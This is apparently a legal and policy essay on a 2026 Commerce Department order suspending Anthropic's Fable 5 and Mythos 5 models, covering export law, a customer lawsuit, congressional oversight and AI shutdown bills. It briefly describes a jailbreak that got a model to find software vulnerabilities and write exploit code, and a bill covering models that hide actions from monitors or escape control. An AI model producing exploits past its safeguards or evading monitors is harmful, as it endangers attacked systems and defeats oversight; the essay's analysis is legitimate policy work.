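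Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's main sentence, which required a license for any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located." The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m., both models were offline, and Anthropic had announced the order and said it disagreed with it.

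Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent the letter. Over the weekend, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, discussed the dispute on X. Bloomberg published the letter's full text on June 16. On June 18, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) noted that the government had still given no official explanation.

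The restrictions ended in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time," according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). Fable 5 remained restricted.

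On June 30 Lutnick lifted the remaining controls and confirmed this on X. Fable returned the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists three commitments that Lutnick attributed to Anthropic in his final letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal if that happened.

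### Two accounts of the risk

Sacks called the jailbreak grave, writing that it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety by refusing to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Lutnick's letter gave a reason more directly tied to foreign countries. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The letter did not give evidence for this.

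Officials had been uneasy before Fable came out. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations to receive Mythos, but Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

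Anthropic said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that Amazon's researchers had obtained some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, code demonstrating how to exploit one. But it reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

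Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this particular finding was minor, although nearly all the public technical detail comes from the company itself. The tests do not resolve the broader worry, because Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it expected that someone would eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of those abilities. An official told Axios that other models had not reached Mythos's level, which would explain why the administration singled out Anthropic.

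The settlement fits that explanation less well. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, and said Commerce's testers considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. But a filter for one technique is a narrow remedy for a danger that had justified a worldwide ban. Anthropic's promises to cooperate on future releases may have mattered to officials as much as the filter did.

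### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS publishes most of its controls, but it can also impose one privately by sending a company an is-informed letter, which binds the company as soon as BIS informs it.

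Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, and that public restrictions often follow. Lutnick signed this one himself, but the regulation he cited allows an official several levels below the Secretary to give the notice, even orally, as long as a written version follows within two working days.

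The letter relied on two provisions. Under section 744.22(b) of the regulations, BIS may require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), Commerce may place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including by informing a person that a license is required. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power.

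Neither provision fits the order well. A risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence will obtain a model is a good reason to require licenses for China and Russia, but a weaker reason to cut off a hospital in Canada or a French engineer in San Francisco. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for its concern, but calls a worldwide license requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

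The power over emerging technologies covers technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which the Act requires to include a public comment period. The government could not have completed that process for these two models in the three days after their release. Commerce's lawyers might point to the department's general 2018 request for comments on emerging technologies, including AI, but that request long predated anything like Mythos.

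### Whether using a model is an export

The letter also relied on the assumption that a company exports a model by letting a foreigner use it. An export normally involves sending something out of the country, but under the deemed-export rule a company also exports controlled technology or source code when it releases either one to a foreign person on American soil. The rule treats that person's home country as the destination. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. The rule most clearly covers a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the model weights, because that engineer has the technology itself.

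Ordinary users never receive the weights. They send requests over the internet to Anthropic's servers, which run the model and return its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this exchange "releases" the model. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The regulations also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it.

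Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS likewise treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code changed hands. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. Its supporters would have had little reason to propose it if they thought BIS already had that power.

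Commerce could reply that enough access to a model amounts to a transfer of the technology, because a user can send the model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of extracting its models' abilities this way, which is known as distillation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) describes another argument, that the answers themselves could be controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might cover instructions for making certain hacking tools. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, defends the government's position more broadly, on the ground that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software.

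These arguments could justify limits on mass querying or on particular kinds of answers. They do less to justify a ban on every use, including a foreign student asking Fable to check an essay. Rozenshtein thought Commerce would have to defend the total ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. He called the legal authority plausible, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground." The government has a fairly strong case for restricting access to the weights, but Bullock's assessment looks more accurate for restrictions on ordinary users.

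### Going to court

Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated. The Export Control Reform Act gave it some reason not to sue, since 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts decisions under the Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Commerce therefore does not normally have to invite public comment before imposing a control. A company also cannot bring the usual claim that an agency acted arbitrarily or ignored the evidence. That claim would have been a natural way for Anthropic to dispute how serious Amazon's findings were.

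A company can still bring constitutional claims, and it can argue that officials acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave them. The second claim is hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court repeated a lower court's description of it as "essentially a Hail Mary pass." Ignoring the order during a lawsuit would have been dangerous, because a willful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison.

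Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the order. The American startup had employees in Canada and had built its litigation software on Fable 5. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and indicated that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported Legion's argument that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other law. Legion also argued that the models' output was informational material, which the emergency economic powers law protects from some restrictions. That argument is less useful here because the order did not rely on that law.

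Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, and there is no public sign that the court has ruled on the order's legality. The government could argue that the case is moot because Legion has its access back. Legion could reply that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue challenging his placement on the No Fly List after the government removed him, because the government had not shown that it would not put him back for the same reasons. That precedent would help Legion defeat a mootness argument, but Legion would still have to win on the merits.

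### What Congress found out

The Act did not require Commerce to warn Congress before sending the letter. Six days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). They based their understanding of the order on "publicly available accounts and discussions with relevant experts." They asked what evidence supported the military intelligence finding, when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process, and whether other developers had received similar letters. They requested answers by June 26 and suggested a classified meeting if necessary.

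In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but Kessler said BIS does not necessarily use the same process for is-informed letters. His answer describes how the bureau treats such letters in general and leaves open whether Commerce could use its power over emerging technologies without first completing the process for identifying them.

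Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the government had made its own assessment of the risks. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done the analysis, he said this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

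Five senators were still asking in August what authority and standards the administration was using, according to a letter described in the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). One was Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. If the order had been a covert action, Warner would normally have been among the first people outside the executive branch to receive the finding.

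### Measured against the definition

The order has a stronger foreign element than its effect on American users suggests. Commerce justified it by citing the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. Denying a foreign military a hacking tool could count as influencing military conditions abroad, even though the company, its engineers and many of the affected customers were in the United States. Officials also worried about attacks on American banks, but the order would still have a foreign purpose alongside that domestic one.

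The order does not meet the definition of covert action because the government did not hide its role. Lutnick signed it, threatened penalties in the department's name and left Anthropic free to disclose who had sent it. When reporters asked, an official confirmed it within a day. The lack of an official explanation on June 18 does not change this, because the government can acknowledge an order without explaining it.

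The National Security Agency's reported lobbying for export controls does not change the result either. The 1991 negotiators wanted each agency's part judged separately, but advising another department to issue a signed order is ordinary government work. The result might be different if an intelligence agency had secretly arranged the jailbreak report to give Commerce a pretext, but there is no evidence that any agency did so.

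### If Anthropic had been forbidden to speak

The Export Control Reform Act gives Commerce no clear power to stop a company from publishing an is-informed letter. Its confidentiality rule, in 50 U.S.C. § 4820(h), restricts what the government may disclose about companies. In August 2022, for example, the chipmaker Nvidia, which had received such a letter, announced in a securities filing that the government had told it to get licenses to sell two advanced chips to China and Russia. To keep Anthropic quiet, officials would have needed a nondisclosure agreement, a classified arrangement or some other legal basis. Anthropic could have challenged an order banning it from speaking under the First Amendment.

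Even if officials had found a way to gag Anthropic, they could not have hidden the shutdown, because Anthropic had released Fable to hundreds of millions of people. The company would have had to blame a technical fault or say nothing, while its foreign employees wondered why they had lost access too. It had also filed confidentially to go public, so its lawyers would have had to decide what to tell investors. A gag might not have lasted long under those conditions. It would have been easier to maintain for a model with few customers, or for an order that made a model less capable without withdrawing it.

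While the gag lasted, most of the scrutiny would have disappeared. Legion would not have known there was an order to challenge. The House members would have had no public accounts to rely on, and cybersecurity experts could not have disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak. Anthropic could still have gone to a judge, perhaps under seal, but without support from customers, competitors or Congress.

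A gag would have made the order a covert action only if officials had also planned to deny sending it and let customers blame a software fault. That plan, together with the order's foreign military purpose, would probably have met the statute's definition. Officials could not easily have called the purpose domestic, because the regulation they cited applies only if there is a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The exclusion for traditional law enforcement would have been a poor defense for an order they meant to disown. As a covert action, the order would have required the President to sign a finding.

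Officials could have kept the matter quiet more simply by getting Anthropic's agreement before sending any letter. Duncan reports that officials had considered export controls some weeks earlier over the South Korean telecommunications company's access to Mythos. Anthropic cut off that access, and the administration did not impose the controls. If Anthropic had also agreed, during the 1 p.m. call on June 12, to withdraw Fable, Commerce would have had no reason to send the letter, and there would have been no order for Bloomberg to publish or Legion to challenge.

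## Where no advance notice is required, and whether Congress should require it

Officials can take most kinds of secret action against an AI company inside the United States without telling Congress beforehand, and they can take several of those kinds without asking a judge either. The table gives the most likely legal route for each of the five test cases. Copying and sabotage take up several rows because the rules depend on who acts and why.

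| Case and likely route | Who decides | Advance notice to Congress | Court approval beforehand | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Confidential order: export control letter | A Commerce official, who may rank well below the Secretary | None | None | The company can sue on narrow grounds |
| B. Copying weights: criminal warrant | The FBI, prosecutors and a judge | None for a single search | Yes | The party searched normally gets notice, often late; Congress gets yearly totals of delayed-notice searches |
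| B. Copying weights: intelligence search aimed at a foreign power or its agent | Senior national security officials and a special court | Only if significant | Yes | The target may never find out |
| C. Sabotage with a domestic aim: normally no lawful route | Whoever gives the order | Only if an intelligence agency takes part and judges it significant | No procedure exists | A lawsuit, if the company can trace the damage |
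| C. Sabotage with a foreign aim: covert action rules | The President | Yes, but the President may delay it | None | The intelligence committees receive updates |
| C. Sabotage with a foreign aim: military cyber operation | The President or the Secretary of Defense | None | None | Notice to the defense committees within 48 hours in some cases, and quarterly briefings |
| D. Secret compulsion: priority order under a classified contract | A contracting officer, within an approved program | None | None | The company can sue; Congress gets general reports |
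| E. Hidden influence: FBI informants | FBI officials | Only if significant | None | Little, unless someone exposes it |

Only the covert action rules require a report to legislators before the operation starts. A judge must approve either kind of search, but no route requires both a judge's approval and notice to Congress. An export control letter, a priority order or the use of a single informant may require neither.

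### Four gaps in the notice rules

Regulators can send private orders that no congressional committee hears about. The duty to keep the intelligence committees informed does not cover a Commerce official's export control letter or an ordinary military contract for a developer's computing time. Legislators may ask a department for copies of its letters, but only if they already suspect the letters exist. Although the Pentagon must notify congressional committees before it excludes a supplier under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, Commerce can cut off the same company's models worldwide without notifying anyone in Congress.

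Officials may not need an order. If a company gives in to a threat or a phone call, there is no document for a reporting rule to cover. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, creates regular occasions for such conversations. It directs several departments to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The developer and the government then choose the early users together.

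The executive order does not require anyone to notify Congress of a test result, a designation or a request to postpone a release. Its confidentiality and nondisclosure terms probably exist mainly to protect developers, but they could also keep such a request private. A developer might well agree to a delay to avoid a letter like the one Anthropic received ten days after Trump signed the order.

In section 3(c) of the order, Trump disclaimed any intention to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the June letter imposed the preclearance regime that the order had disclaimed. That is a fair criticism of the administration's policy, but it would not help a company much in court, because section 3(c) limits only what that section authorizes, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other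 laws.

Several agencies can also split an operation so that no committee sees all of it. Suppose the NSA rates a model as dangerous, Commerce drafts an export-control letter, FBI agents talk privately to two of the developer's engineers, and a Pentagon official mentions the Defense Production Act to the developer's chief executive. The intelligence committees might hear about the NSA's rating. But the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees oversee export controls, the Judiciary committees oversee the FBI's criminal work, and House Financial Services and Senate Banking oversee the Defense Production Act. Each agency could plausibly call its part routine, and none would have to describe the combined pressure on the company.

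The most serious gap concerns copying, sabotage and influence that the company never detects. A company cannot go to court over acts it does not know about, so the law would have to require the officials themselves to report them.

### Extending findings to domestic action

Congress could require the President to sign a finding, and report it to the intelligence committees, before any agency takes secret action against an AI company at home. This duty would apply even if the company never detected the action. It would also help when an operation is divided among agencies. A finding must name every agency that takes a significant part, so the committees would see the roles of the NSA and Commerce in one document.

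The closest published model is Ashley Deeks's *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023). Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former National Security Council lawyer, wanted Congress to regulate the government's own use of high-risk AI. Her law would cover tools that pose a significant risk of loss of life and tools whose disclosure could foreseeably do serious damage to the country's diplomatic or military relations. Her examples include systems that could start an armed conflict on their own and systems that lead directly to decisions to detain people.

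Before authorizing such a tool, the President would sign an "AI Determination." It would describe the tool, name the agencies that may use it, and conclude that its use is lawful, necessary for national security and worth the risk. The President would have to notify certain committees within a short period after signing and keep them informed of significant failures and changes. Deeks also suggested adapting the ban on covert actions intended to influence American politics or media. Her version would also cover uses of AI with a "high likelihood" of such influence, even if officials did not intend it.

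None of the five test cases would fall under this law just because its target is an AI company. If officials copied a developer's weights and then used the model to select military targets, selecting the targets might need a determination, but copying the weights would not. Deeks was concerned with dangers from the government's use of AI, and she expected them to fall mainly on the government, for example when a faulty system provokes another country. Secret action against a developer harms a private company and its customers.

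Her reasons for involving the President and Congress still apply to domestic operations. She argues that the covert action statute makes the President directly accountable, pushes officials to consider alternatives, and gives a few outsiders the chance to provide a "reality check." Administrations have also set up groups of lawyers from several agencies to review draft findings. An official planning to sabotage a training run in Virginia would benefit from these checks at least as much as one planning an operation overseas. Lawyers reviewing the Virginia plan would probably raise the Fourth Amendment.

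Deeks's test for approval would suit domestic action better than the present one because it is based on national security and requires no foreign policy objective. Her trigger would need revision, because a domestic rule should cover acts such as secretly weakening a commercial model, which might not kill anyone or offend a foreign government.

Deeks suggests letting cabinet officials sign the determinations if presidential approval proves too slow or burdensome. That might be enough for a confidential order, but for sabotage it would give up the main advantage of a finding, which is that the President cannot later deny having known.

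In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), a review of Deeks's later book, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice pointed out that notice rules assume separate, identifiable actions, while a military AI system may run in the background all the time. This is less of a problem for secret moves against AI companies, since corrupting a file or sending a letter is a distinct event. The problem remains for an informant who reports for years or a contract that gradually takes over more of a developer's computing capacity. In those cases, Congress could require notice at the start and again after any significant change.

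Patel also asked whether legislators and their staff have the expertise to evaluate what agencies tell them about AI. In June 2026, outside security experts could challenge Commerce's view of the Fable jailbreak because the dispute was public. A committee that received a secret finding could consult such experts only if they had clearances and permission to see the finding, so the committee might have little to compare with the government's account.

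Congress would also have to keep ordinary police work out of the definition. Judges approve thousands of delayed-notice searches a year, and the President cannot sign a finding every time FBI agents secretly examine a cloud server in a fraud case. An exemption for searches within the terms of a warrant would solve most of this problem. It should not cover an intelligence agency that later obtains the copied files for another purpose.

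Critics could object that a procedure for approving secret domestic operations would make them look lawful. For example, officials who had corrupted a model could cite the President's finding to claim the computer crime law's exemption for "lawfully authorized" activity. They could also cite Justice Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown* to argue that Congress had accepted sabotage by setting out how to approve it.

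Congress could add a clause stating that neither a finding nor a notice confers any authority. Section 402 of the 1991 Act, as printed in the House conference report, similarly provides that authorizing funds "shall not be deemed to constitute authority" for an intelligence activity that the Constitution and other laws do not otherwise permit. Section 3093 also bars findings that would authorize a violation of the Constitution or a statute. A domestic version should go further and state that a finding does not make an activity "lawfully authorized" under the computer crime law, and that legislators' silence about an operation does not count as approval.

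A no-authority clause would probably settle the question in court. It would have less effect inside an agency, where an employee with the President's signature on file may feel safe regardless of the statute. Legislators who heard about an operation and did nothing would also find it awkward to condemn the operation later. These drawbacks have to be weighed against the current law, under which officials who wrongly believe a sabotage plan is lawful may never have to explain it to anyone outside the executive branch. With a firm no-authority clause, the extension is worth having for sabotage and for copying that no judge has approved.

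A President would also have a weaker excuse for delaying notice of a domestic operation than of a foreign one. After *Youngstown*, it would be hard to argue that the Constitution entitles a President to hide an attack on domestic industry from the intelligence committees.

### A notice deadline for every power

A more modest reform would leave each power with the official who now holds it and add a short deadline for telling Congress. Any official who privately orders a developer to withdraw, change, supply or hand over a model might have to send the order and its legal basis to named committees within 48 hours. Nobody would have to decide whether the order was covert, had a foreign aim, or counted as intelligence work. Those questions now determine who hears about an operation, and the executive branch usually settles them alone.

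Congress has set 48-hour reporting deadlines before. The War Powers Resolution requires a President who sends forces into hostilities without congressional authorization to report it within 48 hours, and some military cyber operations must be reported within the same period. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks recommends reporting rules even if Congress cannot agree on a full framework law. She lists War Powers reports, notices of offensive cyber operations and annual reports on foreign intelligence surveillance as possible models.

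Under a 48-hour rule, the committees would have had a copy of the June letter by Sunday evening, two days before Bloomberg published the text. If Anthropic had kept the letter private, the rule would have made a much larger difference.

Notice 48 hours after an action may be enough if officials can reverse it, as with a restriction on access. It is much less useful if they have destroyed the only complete copy of a set of weights or given a copy to another agency. Congress could require notice beforehand and allow a delay only in an emergency, much as it does for civilian agencies that exclude a supplier under the 2018 procurement law. An official who delayed notice would have to explain the urgency in writing, which takes little time and leaves a record.

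The deadline would also need a threshold, because priority orders under the Defense Production Act are routine and committees that received all of them would soon stop reading them. A sensible rule might cover orders that restrict a model, demand its weights, require retraining, or take more than a set share of a developer's computing capacity.

Informal pressure is a harder problem for the reform. A reporting rule that covers written orders but not phone calls would give officials a new reason to phone. Congress could extend the rule to requests, but would face the objection that President George H. W. Bush raised to the 1990 bill's clause on requests. A rule covering every request to an AI company would include harmless conversations, many of which the June executive order encourages.

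A narrower rule could apply only when an official asks a company to do something and mentions a legal power or a penalty. It would have covered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026. It might also have covered the government's call to Anthropic on June 12, but the two sides' accounts of that call conflict, so whether the rule applied could have been disputed. The rule would not cover a hint from an official who could ruin a product launch but mentions no legal power or penalty.

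Congress could reduce that problem with a law that lets a developer tell a designated committee about a government demand despite any nondisclosure agreement or gag, with secure arrangements for classified details. This would not help a company that doesn't know what officials are doing, and one that has given in may prefer to keep quiet. But an executive who wanted advice from outside the executive branch could go to the committee before answering the demand.

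### Courts, prohibitions and a public licensing law

The remaining proposal would leave the covert action statute unchanged. Its supporters can argue that an unfair order is still unfair when a few legislators know about it, and that a company needs clear standards and a hearing more than it needs the government to notify eight members of Congress. Courts would continue to apply the Constitution, existing prohibitions would still cover break-ins and sabotage, and a public law would set out when the government may restrict a frontier model (one of the most capable models in existence).

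Three days after the June letter, Rozenshtein wrote that if Washington intends to treat these models as national security assets that it can switch on and off, Congress must provide "meaningful standards and a defined process." He left open whether there should be a licensing regime. He also noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar days before the letter arrived. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to be able to block a model after outside assessors found unacceptable risks, but with safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions."

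R Street's criticism supports the same demand for published standards. R Street objected that Commerce had acted without notice or public criteria, and warned that any administration could now use the method against any laboratory it found inconvenient. It also thought foreign governments would conclude that American models were unreliable and build their own. A public standard would not prevent a bad decision, but the company and a judge could use it to evaluate the decision.

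Two bills introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, show what such a law might look like. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains the bill's emergency powers over models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsor the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earn their operators at least $500 million a year.

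| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| How long an order lasts | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final; renewal needs a fresh finding | No fixed limit |
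| Notice to Congress | A copy of each order, and reports twice a year | A report "upon an order," with no deadline in days |
| Court approval beforehand | None | None |
| The company's recourse | A fast hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, then federal court | A petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, or to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |

Neither bill would require notice to Congress before an order takes effect. Both would still improve on the June letter, because Congress would receive the government's reasons without having to ask. The FRONTIER Act gives the company more protection. It requires each order to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and it gives the company a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order unless the danger is too urgent. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a petition to the Secretary does not suspend the order, and the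 Secretary can reject the petition by not answering for five days.

The AI Kill Switch Act contains the better protection against secrecy, although it seems designed for safety. A company that receives an order must, as far as practicable, tell every operator and user of the system about it. Officials could hardly keep a shutdown like case A secret under this rule, and legislators would learn about it when everyone else did.

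The differences between the triggers would matter in practice. The FRONTIER Act defines "catastrophic risk" as a material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as help with a biological weapon. The AI Kill Switch Act covers unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. It also covers a model that hides its actions from a monitoring system or escapes control.

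The jailbreak that led to the June letter would probably not have qualified under the AI Kill Switch Act. Researchers had bypassed a safeguard, but the model had not caused mass harm or resisted its operators, and the bill excludes events during structured testing. Commerce could still have sent its letter, because the bill does not stop other departments from using other laws.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to close that route. According to Trahan's summary, its emergency procedure would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A President who used another law for that purpose would be defying Congress and in the weakest of Jackson's three positions. But Commerce justified the June letter by citing the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. Officials could cite that risk again and argue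 that the exclusive procedure did not apply. The clause would protect developers only if judges looked past the stated reason, or if Congress extended it to every national security ground for switching off a model.

Both bills would leave much of the secrecy problem unsolved. They regulate orders to restrict a model, so they would not govern an order to supply one, as in case D. They also would not expose copying or sabotage that officials conceal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to report a critical safety incident to an under secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and Trahan's summary includes unauthorized access to weights among such incidents. If a government agency stole the weights, as in case B, the developer would be reporting the theft to another part of the same government. Congress would receive only anonymized, combined information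 about such incidents in an annual report.

Broader licensing could also strengthen informal pressure. A developer that needs a department's permission to release each new model has a reason to accept that department's suggestions, including ones unrelated to safety. Published criteria and quick access to a judge reduce this danger, but a company may still value a good relationship with its regulator more than winning one case.

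Congress could also prohibit acts that no licensing law would cover. It could forbid federal officials to alter or damage an American developer's systems without a court order, except in an immediate emergency, and narrow the exemption in the computer crime law to match. It could also let the developer sue for damages, with more time to sue if officials had concealed their part. These changes would remove several excuses for sabotage. But enforcing them would still depend on someone discovering the sabotage, so they would work better alongside a reporting duty than in place of one.

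### Prospects in Congress

None of these changes was close to becoming law in early December 2026. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that agreement was still hard to reach while President Trump opposed regulation. The same day, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

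The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. On November 19, Trahan had published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would preserve stronger state laws, but no new bill text had followed.

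On November 30, Amodei again called for AI regulation, proposing rules in five areas, as Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. The five areas include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block dangerous training, but not notice to Congress. Developers' proposals understandably focus on what companies should do and what the government may do to them, so Congress may have to write a notice requirement itself.

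Congress would also have to decide who receives advance notice. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act went to the Homeland Security Committee, and covert action findings go to the intelligence committees. If Congress passed a separate law from each of these groups of committees, it could reproduce the divided oversight that lets agencies split an operation today. Deeks accepts that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies might need separate framework laws because they answer to different committees, but separate laws would carry the same risk.

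A joint committee on AI could help. Deeks has proposed one with a permanent expert staff and a national security subcommittee. Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee on AI safety, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy created in 1946, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The idea has a better chance than it had in the summer because Democrats are due to take control of both chambers in January 2027.

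The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep Congress's atomic energy committee "fully and currently informed," the same words Congress later used for the intelligence committees. The committee therefore did not have to rely on newspapers or on companies willing to talk. The duty was simple to write because one commission controlled nearly all the government's atomic work. A joint committee on AI would need a similar duty that binds Commerce, the Pentagon, the FBI and the White House staff, including when they act together.
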